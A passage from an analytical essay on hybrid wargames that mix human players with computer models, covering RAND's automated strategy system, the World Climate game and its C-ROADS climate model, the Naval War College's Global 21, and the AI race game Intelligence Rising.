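The developers were more confident about transparency. RAND staff called the system an "assumptions trap" because the scenario was an output of the game. An analyst who wanted to reproduce an official planning scenario had to find out what everyone would have to believe and do for it to happen. *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) argues that programmed players make the reasons for their actions explicit and so open to debate. Davis and Winnefeld found that much of the insight came from framing the problem and designing experiments for the system. That benefit does not depend on the rules being right. Davis and Winnefeld conceded that the programs "can be no better than the programmed rules", and listed misuses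 to avoid, such as trying to prove one strategy superior or treating the system as "an answer machine". They also feared a flood of self-serving studies that would confuse officials and discredit the method.

Automated runs suited comparisons of forces or war plans under many assumptions, while human teams suited questions about perception and deterrence. Human teams could also help analysts try out ideas before turning them into rules. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) reports that experience with the prototype had raised very challenging issues about how to use humans and machines effectively.

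### What automation gave up

Automating the players turned predictions about their behaviour into equations assumed to be true. Once a programmer had written into Ivan 2 that cautious Soviet leaders would back down, every run repeated that assumption. Bremer could compare his automated nations with data on real ones, but RAND had no record of a nuclear war between superpowers to compare its automated players with.

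Running several Ivans helps with part of this problem. If a war plan fails against all of them, planners have a reason to worry that does not depend on one view of Soviet character. Success against all of them is less reassuring, because the specialists who wrote the Ivans may share a blind spot. People playing Red could have exposed one. The system allowed such a test in principle, since a human team could take over at the same point as an Ivan and analysts could compare their choices. Davis and Winnefeld mention small exercises with human teams, but as evidence that the Scenario Agent was flexible enough to develop further, which is a lower standard than behaving as real governments would.

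Some people in the field doubted that repeatability mattered so much. *Beyond the Black Box* (1987), a thesis on strategic wargaming, treats games as sources of "synthetic history" to be interpreted by methods like a historian's. On this view, a game is no more defective for being unrepeatable than a real crisis is. This is a good defence of studying single games closely, but it doesn't give a planner a way to find out how much difference a particular force or decision made, which is what the Pentagon had asked for.

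The disagreement outlasted the Cold War. The Dupuy Institute's *Paul Davis (RAND) on Bugaboos* (2019) quotes Davis on a 2016 wargaming workshop, where he was struck that one group of attendees felt human gaming was just a kind of modelling, while the other felt it was something very different.

### After the prototype

By 1985 several RAND projects were using the system. A study of NATO's defences used only the Force Agent, the combat model, with a human operator. Shukiar expected to give one government agency the Force Agent on its own within months, and several agencies the full system, including the programs that had replaced the players, the following year. One of his remaining worries was whether RAND could write the war plans in a form that specialists could review and change without much help from programmers. RAND continued the work under the name RAND Strategy Assessment System,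 and in the 1990s developed a successor, the Joint Integrated Contingency Model, which concentrated on military campaigns.

Davis later criticised the way the Pentagon used models. In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, Davis (2010) argues that leaving out a factor such as morale amounts to assuming that it has no effect, which is not cautious. He also objects to planning around a single scenario. He recalls that analysts of the Persian Gulf in the 1980s concentrated so heavily on a Soviet threat that they were unprepared for the more credible one from Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in 1990. In the RSAC's own experiments of 1982, the project could vary the allies, the forces and the Ivans, but every run started from a modified official scenario with a Soviet invasion of the region.

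Davis later gave human players a central role again. In *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (2017), he starts with a model based on theory, designs a human game to examine what the model may have missed, and then revises the model. He tried one cycle of this with a game held in Seoul about a crisis on the Korean peninsula. The game confirmed many aspects of the model but also revealed shortcomings, so he added options and considerations to the model.

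The shortcomings are stronger evidence than the confirmations. A single group of players may agree with a model because they have read the same theories as its author, or because the game presents the problem in the model's terms. But if players point out an option that the model lacks, the omission is real regardless of who they are, although it takes further work to establish whether real leaders would use that option. Davis recommends the method when a model already captures considerable knowledge. He thinks other approaches work better when no good model exists or when the aim is to find wholly new ideas.

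Davis still sees a use for automated players. In *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, Davis (2022) describes the cycle as one way among others to connect games with analysis, and still wants many runs under different assumptions about how Red thinks. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) see a role for AI both in simulated agents and in aids for human players. They want AI in both roles to help with understanding how an adversary might see a crisis while acting on uncertain or mistaken information. RAND had still not implemented that part of the Red and Blue Agents in 1985.

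## World Climate: negotiators and a tested climate model

In World Climate, a game of UN climate negotiations, teams represent countries or groups of countries and negotiate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. A climate model called C-ROADS then computes how much the world would warm. Scientists can check this model against records going back to 1850, whereas RAND had no real superpower war to check its programs against. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 42,000 people in 77 countries played the game between August 2015 and May 2018.

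C-ROADS was originally a tool for real negotiators. *Management flight simulators to support climate negotiations* (Sterman, Fiddaman and colleagues, 2013) explains that countries stated their targets in incompatible ways, such as cuts from 1990 emissions, cuts from a forecast, or cuts relative to the size of their economies. Delegates at a 2009 meeting in Bonn complained that they could not make sense of the competing proposals, and the large climate models that might have helped were too slow to use during talks. C-ROADS runs in about a second on a laptop, and the US State Department used it to analyse other governments' offers.

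### A round of negotiation

The standard game has six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. Each receives a two-page memo on its emissions, negotiating goals, public opinion and exposure to climate risks. A facilitator playing the UN Secretary-General gives a short talk on climate change and asks the delegations to keep warming by 2100 well below 2 °C above preindustrial levels.

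Each delegation decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and by what percentage a year. It also sets its effort to protect and plant forests on a scale from 0 to 100, and decides how much to pay into the UN's Green Climate Fund or request from it. The delegations bargain face to face, and then a representative of each announces its pledge in a short speech. For example, China might offer to halt growth in its emissions in 2035 and cut them by 1 percent a year from 2040, provided that richer countries pay more into the fund. Only the dates and the percentage from this offer go into C-ROADS, so the condition about money matters only if it changes what another delegation pledges.

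In the experience of Rooney-Varga and colleagues, the first round always misses the target, and often leads to warming of about 3.3 °C by 2100. In many sessions, global emissions peak between 2030 and 2040 and then fall slightly. Players expect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to fall too, and are surprised when it keeps rising. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub. Emissions are the water from the tap, and the carbon that land and oceans absorb is the water going down the drain. The tap runs about twice as fast as the drain, so turning the tap down slightly only makes the bath fill more slowly.

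The facilitator then shows what that much warming would do to coastal cities, food production and water supplies, and the delegations negotiate again. Some sessions have time for a third round before the closing discussion. A session takes an hour and a half to three hours.

In each round, the players reconsider the same decision about the rest of the century in response to a forecast. Unlike the turns of the Inter-Nation Simulation, the rounds do not move forward in time.

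### From emissions to warming

C-ROADS first works out how much of the emitted carbon stays in the air. Plants absorb more carbon as its concentration rises, but warming weakens this effect:

Plant uptake = initial uptake × (1 + b × ln(C/C₀)) × (1 − k × T)

C is the carbon in the atmosphere, C₀ is its preindustrial value, and T is the warming so far. The constants b and k set the strength of the two effects. The ocean also absorbs carbon, but its chemistry limits how much. The ocean initially holds about 60 times as much carbon as the preindustrial atmosphere, yet responds to added carbon as if it held only six times as much.

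The model then computes the extra heat that the carbon dioxide traps:

Heat trapped = g × ln(C/C₀)

Heat lost to space = g × ln 2 × T/S

Here g is a constant and S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, set to 3 °C by default. The surface warms as long as it traps more heat than it loses to space and to the deep ocean. Once temperatures have settled, the two expressions are equal, and the warming is S × ln(C/C₀)/ln 2.

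Sterman and colleagues used the model to compare the pledges governments had made by the end of 2011. The emissions and concentrations in the table combine all greenhouse gases, expressed as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

| Scenario | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Concentration in 2100 (parts per million) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 146 | 1,438 | 5.0 °C |
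| Confirmed pledges | 121 | 1,209 | 4.5 °C |
| Confirmed and possible pledges | 74 | 852 | 3.5 °C |
| The same, with cuts continuing after the last pledged year | 60 | 785 | 3.3 °C |
| Low-emissions path | 11 | 495 | 2.0 °C |

The fourth scenario leads to the same warming as a typical first round of the game. Its concentration is about 2.8 times the preindustrial level of roughly 280 parts per million, which by the formula would eventually cause about 4.5 °C of warming. The model gives only 3.3 °C for 2100 because the oceans would still be absorbing heat. Few players could work out this delay in their heads during a negotiation, so it helps to have a computer calculate it.

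### How the developers checked the model

Sterman and colleagues ran the model from 1850 with historical emissions and compared the results with measurements. Its typical error was 2.25 parts per million for carbon dioxide and 0.13 °C for temperature. Most of the temperature error came from year-to-year fluctuations that the model leaves out.

A good fit to the past is limited evidence that a model will be accurate for 2100, when the world may be much warmer than at any time in the record. The developers therefore also compared C-ROADS with the larger models in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change. Across scenarios from very high to low emissions, its projections for 2100 differed from theirs by less than 0.1 °C on average. This comparison shows that C-ROADS loses little accuracy by being simpler than the larger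 models, but it would not reveal an error that the larger models share.

Small differences also remain between the established models. In the highest-emissions scenario, C-ROADS was about 0.1 °C warmer than the IPCC projection and about 0.1 °C cooler than MAGICC, another simple climate model, so no C-ROADS setting could have matched both.

The developers have continued to check the model. According to Climate Interactive's *C-ROADS Technical Reference*, they now fit four constants of the carbon cycle together, using atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1850 to 2024, estimates of how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, and data on ocean chemistry. Fitting the constants together makes it harder to miss an error in the model's forests because an opposite error in its ocean cancels it out. The developers also limit how much carbon the model's ocean takes up when they hold carbon dioxide and temperature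 at their 1850 levels, since any large uptake would be an artefact of the starting values.

Climate Interactive reports one clear disagreement between C-ROADS and other models. C-ROADS projects more farmland and less forest because, unlike the others, it includes the effect of heat on crop yields. The developers ran these tests themselves, but they used measurements and projections that other people had produced, so the model could have failed.

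Some important quantities are still poorly known. In the 2013 version, the default settings included no extra methane from thawing permafrost and no acceleration in ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica. Sterman and colleagues said that the model therefore probably underestimated future warming and sea level rise. Users can change these settings and the climate sensitivity, so a facilitator could rerun one agreement under several assumptions as a small exercise in exploratory modelling.

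### Pledges that nobody can break

The model takes emissions as an input, as though governments could set them directly. Sterman and colleagues acknowledge that real emissions depend on energy demand, prices, technology and regulation. They left out the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from climate change because data did not constrain either well and experts disagreed about both. The model therefore shows no job losses or electoral defeats when a delegation pledges steep cuts.

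C-ROADS also makes the large assumption that every pledge is kept. The game's developers, Sterman, Franck and colleagues (2015), observe in *WORLD CLIMATE* that even if negotiators agreed on a binding treaty, many nations could not ratify it or carry it out, because too few of their citizens supported emissions cuts. But the game has no parliaments, and no later turn in which a government could abandon its pledge. A game about an AI race with the same design would leave out one of the main questions, how long rivals would keep to a pause.

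Players supply the emissions, so C-ROADS does not predict how they will behave in the negotiations. Climate Interactive states that the model does not assume optimal decision-making. If every delegation refused to cut emissions, the model would compute the resulting warming, and the refusal would not be evidence against any of its equations.

Researchers might still learn something about negotiators from the runs. Rooney-Varga and colleagues write that first-round pledges often resemble those that governments made under the 2015 Paris Agreement. However, this is an impression from running the game, and the resemblance may come from the memos, which contain each delegation's negotiating goals.

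### What players learn

The 2018 evaluation covered 2,042 participants in 39 sessions in eight countries. They ranged from school pupils to business executives and answered surveys before and after the game. The researchers had usable, matched surveys for 42 percent of them. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the effect size is the average change divided by the spread of the scores. By the convention Rooney-Varga and colleagues use, an effect size of 0.3 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

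| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that people cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of its impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The gain in understanding accumulation is the most impressive, because earlier experiments found that even highly educated adults struggle with it. But the average score afterwards was only 0.50, even though the facilitator had explained accumulation with a bathtub analogy.

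The study had no control group. Since every session began with a talk on climate change, the talk alone might have produced some of the gain in knowledge. The first survey may also have made people more attentive to the topics it asked about. Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge this possible effect of the survey, and note that they did not compare the game with a lecture or check whether people did what they said they would. They found similar gains among the 44 percent of participants who had to attend as part of an unrelated course or programme. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts explain the results, but it doesn't separate the effect of the game from that of the talk.

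The lack of a control group also makes one result hard to interpret. For impacts, urgency, hope and intention, the third of participants with the lowest starting scores made medium to large gains, with effect sizes from 0.61 to 0.86, while the third with the highest starting scores fell slightly. Rooney-Varga and colleagues explain that people near the top of the scale had little room to improve. But people with unusually low or high scores on one survey also tend to score closer to average on the next, even if nothing has happened to them. Both explanations fit, and a control group would have shown how much of the change came from this tendency.

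Participants whose sense of urgency and hope increased also tended to report stronger intentions to act. Gains in knowledge had no significant association with intentions. Urgency also rose from 0.70 to 0.77 among American participants who opposed government regulation of markets. Rooney-Varga and colleagues regard the emotional effect as a strength of the game, and it probably is when the model is sound. But the effect supports the worry that hybrid games make models more persuasive. If people's motivation depends more on how the result feels than on how well they understand it, a game with a badly wrong model might motivate them just as much.

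### Later evaluations and a less certain model

Later research has used interviews and more senior participants. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* summarises a qualitative study of World Climate that found group discussion guided by C-ROADS could improve students' knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. In 2025 and 2026 the group published studies of En-ROADS, a sister model that computes energy use and emissions from policies such as carbon taxes. *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) examined role-play with this model. Climate Interactive's *New Study* reports that the results were consistent across participants of different social backgrounds and political values.

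In *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers*, Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026) studied people with influence over policy. According to Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026), nearly 1,000 people, including members of Congress, mayors, diplomats and senior executives, took part in 37 sessions. The researchers surveyed them before and after each session and interviewed some of them later, and many reported more motivation to act. The choice of participants answers the objection that only students had played, which the Inter-Nation Simulation never fully overcame. As in 2018, the research team included people who had developed the simulator.

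The change of model matters as much as the change of participants. MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* says that leaders learned to distinguish popular but low-impact measures from proven solutions. In the game, En-ROADS determines which measures have a high impact, partly from equations about energy costs and investment. Sterman and colleagues had kept economic questions like these out of C-ROADS because they were too uncertain. En-ROADS may handle them well, but players can't easily tell how much of the temperature on the screen depends on physics and how much on economics.

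*Collaborative quality assessment of simulation-based interactive learning environments for climate education*, which asked 104 learners to help define what makes En-ROADS good, notes that most evaluations of such tools focus on learning outcomes chosen in advance. Such an evaluation can show that players learned the intended lesson, but not that the lesson is true. Plenty of other evidence supports the bathtub model, from atmospheric measurements to the conservation of mass.

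An AI race game in the same format would have no such evidence behind its central result. When a player asks why the temperature is still rising, a World Climate facilitator can point to measurements that other scientists made. In an AI race game, two teams might announce a slowdown, see a 40 percent probability of catastrophe on the screen and negotiate a stricter slowdown. That 40 percent would come from an accident function the designers chose, with parameters that nobody has been able to measure. The players could still become more worried and more willing to cooperate, and a before-and-after survey would show this as a success.

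## Global 21: combat simulation inside a naval wargame

In Global 21, the US Naval War College put a detailed simulation inside a wargame with more than 700 participants. The college ran the game in Newport, Rhode Island, over nine 20-hour days in support of the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk call it the largest and most sophisticated wargame in the college's history in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, but most of their account covers the difficulties. A naval simulation is also harder to check than the climate model in World Climate, because modern fleets have hardly ever fought each other, whereas scientists measure the atmosphere all the time.

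### What the simulation computed

US officers commonly divide an attack into six steps: find the target, fix its position, track it, assign a weapon to it, engage it and assess the damage. The simulation tools in Global 21, called Virtual Wizard, used detailed models of individual units and their environment to help adjudicators with the first three steps, and only for some of the surface ships. Compton and colleagues call modelling and simulation the heartbeat of adjudication in the game, despite describing this limited role. They discuss using several models at once for missile fire, logistics, losses and air defence as a further development that would make the game harder to run.

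The college had a good reason to start with finding ships. Burns and colleagues report that speakers at its 2022 forum on adjudication agreed that the results of shooting were relatively easy to judge. The speakers found reconnaissance much harder, such as working out what a fleet can no longer do after it loses a group of satellites.

Turning orders into model inputs took more work than in World Climate. Most of the college's games study decisions by senior commanders and leave out tactical detail. A combat simulation needs that detail, including each ship's position, course and speed, the shape of its formation and the number of missiles in a salvo. The college therefore had a few players serve as Battle Watch officers for Red and Blue. They followed the battle minute by minute while the simulation ran and made the tactical decisions it needed, within the orders their side had already submitted.

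Suppose a Blue commander orders a group of destroyers to pass through a strait unseen. The Battle Watch chooses the route and speed, and Virtual Wizard computes whether Red finds the ships. If a Red patrol aircraft approaches during the run, the Battle Watch must decide whether the destroyers turn back. If Red then finds and attacks them, any losses may be due to the commander's plan or to the Battle Watch's choice of route. Global 21 needed several analysts in the adjudication cell to help separate the commanders' decisions from the Battle Watch's, so that the Battle Watch's choices would not be mistaken for evidence of how fleet commanders plan.

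### Time and staff

In the college's usual games, players write orders and adjudicators carry them out, acting as subordinate commanders. Experts then decide the results of combat before the next turn. The time for adjudication is already short. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the college, told the 2022 forum that a game with two moves a day leaves about two hours for each adjudication. In an earlier game, Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. Sorting the orders can take a third of the available time, which would leave 80 minutes of a two-hour adjudication, or seven seconds per order if adjudicators took them one at a time.

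During this pause, staff also have to run the simulation, check its output, explain any strange results and put the numbers into a form players can use. A detailed simulation may also need human decisions partway through a run. Compton and colleagues found that adjudication starts to resemble a continuous process, in which staff may have to begin before the players finish their move. A game that once needed a fairly small adjudication cell may need model operators, data managers, technical specialists and analysts working in parallel. Virtual Wizard and the game's AI tools also required more computers and physical space, as well as people who could connect the systems.

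These demands can affect the design of the game. If a model takes an hour to run, designers may set the length of a turn to suit it. If it accepts only certain kinds of orders, staff have to force the players' ideas into those categories. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may end up building the game around what their models can process instead of the decisions they want to study.

Designers can relieve the pressure by slowing the game down or simplifying the model. The Navy Warfare Development Command runs a series of games by email in which teams have two weeks to make a move and adjudicators have two more to work out the results. A four-move game therefore takes 16 weeks, and the designer, Will Startin, acknowledged that it is harder to keep distant players interested. *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (2019), an earlier study for the college, found no agreed method for linking strategy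 and tactics in one game. Its suggestions included settling some events in advance and using aggregated models, which represent forces in less detail. Global 21 instead used more detailed models because its objectives required accurate combat results.

A race model as simple as Gan's would avoid most of the delay, but staff would still have to interpret the teams' orders. Startin said his command had not found a satisfactory tool to automate that task.

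### AI tools in the analysis

Global 21 also used AI to analyse the game as it ran. Analysts uploaded data to the Air Force Wargaming Institute's Multi-Agent Generative Engine (MAGE), which helped them pick out findings relevant to the game's research questions. They also tried several large language models. The analysts kept MAGE's findings separate from people's findings and then compared the two. This was sensible, because agreement would mean little if the analysts had read MAGE's list first.

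Compton and colleagues conclude that such tools are improving but can't yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools had trouble recognising which player decisions mattered to the wider operation, combining information from different kinds of source, and separating important events from the noise of a large battle. This judgement applies to the tools on the college's secure network, which may not have been the best available. Even a much better tool would only have helped to establish what happened in the game, not whether Virtual Wizard was right about which ships Red would find.

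### Experts, tables and campaign models

Without a simulation, adjudicators have to rely on experts, fixed tables or both. Pellegrino argued at the forum that experts also follow rules, but build them from personal experience, which varies widely. Much of that experience comes from peacetime, and he doubted that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea. Players often reject the experts' rulings, and each side concludes that the other doesn't know how to make the game work.

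Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that designs many games for the US military, defended expert debate. He argued that it lets everyone hear the reasons for a ruling, and that when a game concerns new technology, nobody knows the numbers a model would need. He also argued that more detailed models add little accuracy, because the players are the largest source of error in a wargame. Even real decision-makers may act differently in a war than they do in a game.

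The players' decisions may be the largest source of error, but they depend partly on the results the model gives them, which is a problem for this last argument. BrainSTORM, for example, is a wargame built on the STORM simulation, and it usually stops every 12 simulated hours for new orders. Its developers held a tournament of 30 games in which an expert wargamer played against a person who received AI advice. In the first round, the expert lost 94 aircraft and the opponent lost one. The expert then pulled forces back to defend an aircraft carrier, which left it exposed to enemy weapons. If the model had put the losses at ten aircraft, the expert might have kept attacking.

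STORM computes ground battles from a set of coefficients instead of simulating every shot, so it can work through 30 days of fighting between ten brigades on each side in seconds. A US Army method derives the coefficients from a more detailed model's figures for losses and ammunition use in a notional 48-hour battle. Battles at sea were harder to adjudicate because they involved so many possible engagements, each with its own probability of a kill.

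The War College's Halsey Alfa group, which studies a war in the Pacific, uses spreadsheet tables that both teams can see. The tables draw on real operations, exercises, weapons tests, intelligence, campaign studies and a book of combat assessments from the group's earlier games. Reusing those assessments saves work and keeps games consistent. But if adjudicators in one game guess that a missile hits half the time, a later group may find that figure in the book and mistake it for evidence because they don't know where it came from.

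### The "base of sand" criticism

*The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), by Davis and Donald Blumenthal, argued that many of the US military's combat models rest on weak empirical foundations. Davis had directed the RAND Strategy Assessment Center, and Blumenthal was a consultant to the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. They circulated a draft among senior Pentagon officials in early 1990. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, had already called the scientific understanding of conventional war relatively primitive. A 1975 RAND study by John Stockfisch had also urged moving a large share of model-building talent to empirical work, including operational testing, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017).

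The Gulf War soon tested the models. In September 1990 the press reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded, and attributed it to Pentagon computer models. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, who did not use a quantitative model, predicted fewer than 1,000 Americans killed and a victory within a week, and came closest to the result. The Dupuy Institute thinks the early official figures probably assumed a frontal attack that the coalition never made, so a good model could have produced them from the wrong plan. But in mid-February 1991, well after the plan had changed, the Army's personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days. Mearsheimer's success is weaker evidence against the models, since it was only one forecast.

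Lanchester's equations have also fit data from older battles poorly. The Dupuy Institute lists nine attempts since 1975 to fit them to data on land combat, mostly from the Second World War, and none confirmed the equations' best-known form. The institute is not neutral, since it continues the work of Trevor Dupuy, who had his own combat model. All nine tests used the institute's data, but other researchers ran eight of them independently. The tests provide little evidence about fighting at sea or in the air.

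A wargame played without a computer can still rely on equations. For a 2016 study of a hypothetical Russian attack on the Baltic states, RAND analysts used a board game because existing models were poor at representing scattered forces that manoeuvre around each other. The tables that decided combat in the game drew partly on Lanchester's equations and on the results of other models.

### The modellers' replies

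Philip Costello, a Navy engineer who brought simulations to earlier Global War Games at the college, told NAVSEA, the command responsible for the Navy's ships, that simulations give higher fidelity and more confidence than a group of experts debating. He added that a commander can learn from the data "what most likely will happen". This goes further than the 2022 forum, where participants agreed that adjudication should produce plausible outcomes, not predictions. More confidence is also useful only if the results are reliable.

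Three Army analysts, Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer, responded to the criticism in their 2018 article, *Perspectives on Combat Modeling*. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Engaging the Phalanx (part 7 of 7)* (2019), they cited the Davis and Blumenthal paper but never said whether the problem was real. This summary comes from an opponent, since the analysts' article was partly a rebuttal of an earlier post by the institute.

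Other modellers largely accepted the criticism and proposed ways to improve the models. Hillestad, Bennett and Moore (1996), in *Modeling for Campaign Analysis*, recommended a set of different models instead of one "supermodel", more research on the most important features of combat, and peer review. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, complained that people too often argued over labels such as "Lanchester model" instead of discussing how combat works. A chapter published by the National Academies proposed more ambitious detailed simulations that could supply better numbers for simpler models. It acknowledged that earlier attempts had suffered because the detailed models covered too little and lacked information even about what they did cover.

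More detail helps most when somebody can measure the details. The Navy can test in peacetime how far away a radar detects a ship, so the part of the battle that Virtual Wizard computed may be easier to check than most. But an attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose the chance of finding a ship is 0.8, the chance of keeping track of it is 0.9, and the chance of then hitting and disabling it is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the three, between 14 and 43 percent. The range would be wider if the first two chances were also guesses, so simulating those steps well is useful. But even a perfect simulation of them leaves a threefold uncertainty, which only better evidence about the last step can reduce.

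Even finding a ship depends partly on people. Craig Koerner of the Halsey Alfa group asked what happens when a headquarters is so busy that a vulnerable unit slips through unseen. He said that nobody really knows, and that it is extremely hard to model. A more detailed radar model would not help. STORM's method for ground combat has a similar weakness. It replaces a guess about a brigade's losses with the output of a more detailed model, so any error in that model carries over into STORM's coefficients.

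Detail can also make a game look more accurate than it is. Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School told the forum that linking several combat simulations gives the appearance of greater fidelity. He added that such systems can fail in many ways and suit training better than analysis. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory matches the depth of adjudication to the purpose of the game. Its exploratory games need only plausible results, and when a question requires precise figures, the laboratory usually refers it to specialists in simulation or experiments.

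## Intelligence Rising: an AI race game with counters and human judges

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Teams play governments and technology companies, and a facilitator works out what happens using dice, a chart of possible technologies and a few numerical scores. The game has no counterpart to C-ROADS or Virtual Wizard. Its developers wrote rules for some events and left the rest to the facilitator, so it computes less than any of the four earlier hybrids.

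The game grew out of an exercise in July 2017 involving Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and two researchers at Oxford. For two years it had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", as Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox explain in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). By then the developers had held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, but the scenarios varied so much that patterns were hard to identify. They then added fixed teams, a chart of technologies and rules for research. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, changes like these made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needed.

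### Teams, actions and dice

The standard game has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Most groups have 8 to 12 players. They play four to six rounds of about half an hour, each representing two years.

In each round the teams negotiate, then commit to their moves before learning what the others have done. Each team takes two policy actions, which can be anything the players think their government or company could do, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or blockading a port. At least one of the two must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's slides for new players. Having only two actions forces teams to set priorities. If the American team uses one to win an election and the other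 to confront the Chinese navy, it has none left for regulating AI.

Each team has scores for budget, soft power (influence over opinion and other actors), hard power (military force) and cyber power. Teams draw on these scores when they act and can build them up. The teams share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

Each team also divides its AI "talent" among research projects. Basic research opens new parts of a technology tree, and further work turns discoveries into products and capabilities. For example, a team that develops a general language model gains a point of talent. It can then develop a text-completion product worth a point of budget, or automated propaganda worth a point of soft power.

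One branch of the tree covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level contains two kinds of radically transformative AI (RTAI), which is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a system that acts as an agent in pursuit of goals. The second is comprehensive AI services, a collection of more limited systems that together can do the same range of work.

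In the first structured version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had put into a project. According to the players' slides, a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die counts as a success. If a project needs one success, one unit of talent gives a 33 percent chance, three units 70 percent and six units 91 percent. This dice rule is the closest the game comes to an equation for capability growth.

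A team wins by safely developing either kind of RTAI, or by leading every rival by 3 points in one of the four scores for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability falls to 0, or if any team develops RTAI without enough safety measures. The slides list no way for all four teams to win together, so players who race are partly doing what the rules reward.

### A broken agreement

In one online game facilitated by Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's designers, the American team spent six years of game time arranging a treaty in which all four teams agreed to stop most research on stronger AI and concentrate on safety. Companies that no player controlled continued the research anyway. Meanwhile, China had used secret actions to build up its cyber power and was close to winning that way.

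In the decisive round, the American team agreed to ignore a violation. Alphabet was supposed to develop autonomous cyber weapons, which would deny China its lead. Instead, Alphabet openly put its talent into human-level decision-making, the last step before AGI. Alphabet's player had wanted to do this in secret but hadn't understood how secret moves worked. The American players had already used both their actions and couldn't think of a response in the two minutes they had left.

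China then attacked Alphabet, committing 3 points of hard power and 7 of cyber power. The person playing China later recalled that Gruetzemacher had said in a private call that other countries would condone the use of force. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. China then developed comprehensive AI services and spent years checking their safety. A roll of a ten-sided die made the system safe, and China used it to establish its rule over the world.

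Alphabet's attempt failed on a dice roll, but the damage from the attack determined how many dice Alphabet could roll. The players' rules do not specify how much talent an invasion destroys, so the facilitator had to decide. Alphabet had a 33 percent chance of a success with one unit and would have had an 80 percent chance with four. Gruetzemacher later wrote that dice should have settled whether Alphabet could keep its research secret, but that the move had caught him off guard.

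### What the rules settle and what the facilitator decides

The facilitator does the work of a white cell, usually alone. The table sorts the main mechanics as described in the players' slides and in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025).

| Event | What rules or dice settle | What the facilitator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Which technologies are available, and whether a project succeeds | Whether companies outside the game make breakthroughs |
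| Policy actions | Success or failure, from dice and scores | What an unusual action requires and what follows from it |
| US elections | A roll every second round | How far unrest or the economy affects the roll |
| Treaties | Each team secretly chooses whether to comply | Whether to hold this check, and how easy cheating is |
| Global stability | The starting score, and defeat at 0 | How much a war or other unplanned crisis lowers it |
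| Safety of RTAI | A roll for each team that deploys it | How to resolve the degree of safety |

In Turnitsa's terms, this is semi-rigid adjudication that leans towards free adjudication. The dice make some rulings look more mechanical than they are. For instance, if an American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra roll for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The study reports that nationalisation was more common in China and often gave it an advantage. Part of that advantage came from the facilitators' belief that nationalisation is harder in the United States.

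The last row of the table matters most, because the safety of RTAI determines whether the world survives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators resolved it differently. Suppose two teams deploy RTAI in the final round, and both systems must be safe to avoid disaster. A facilitator who gives each team an 80 percent chance of having a safe system makes a good outcome 64 percent likely. Another who gives each team 60 percent after the same play makes it 36 percent likely. The teams' work on safety can inform these odds, but neither the slides nor the study gives a formula. The Armstrong model's accident function may be wrong, but it gives the same probability to every group that makes the same choices.

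### Forty-three games

The 2025 study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The three facilitators, Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox, all helped to create Intelligence Rising and co-wrote the study.

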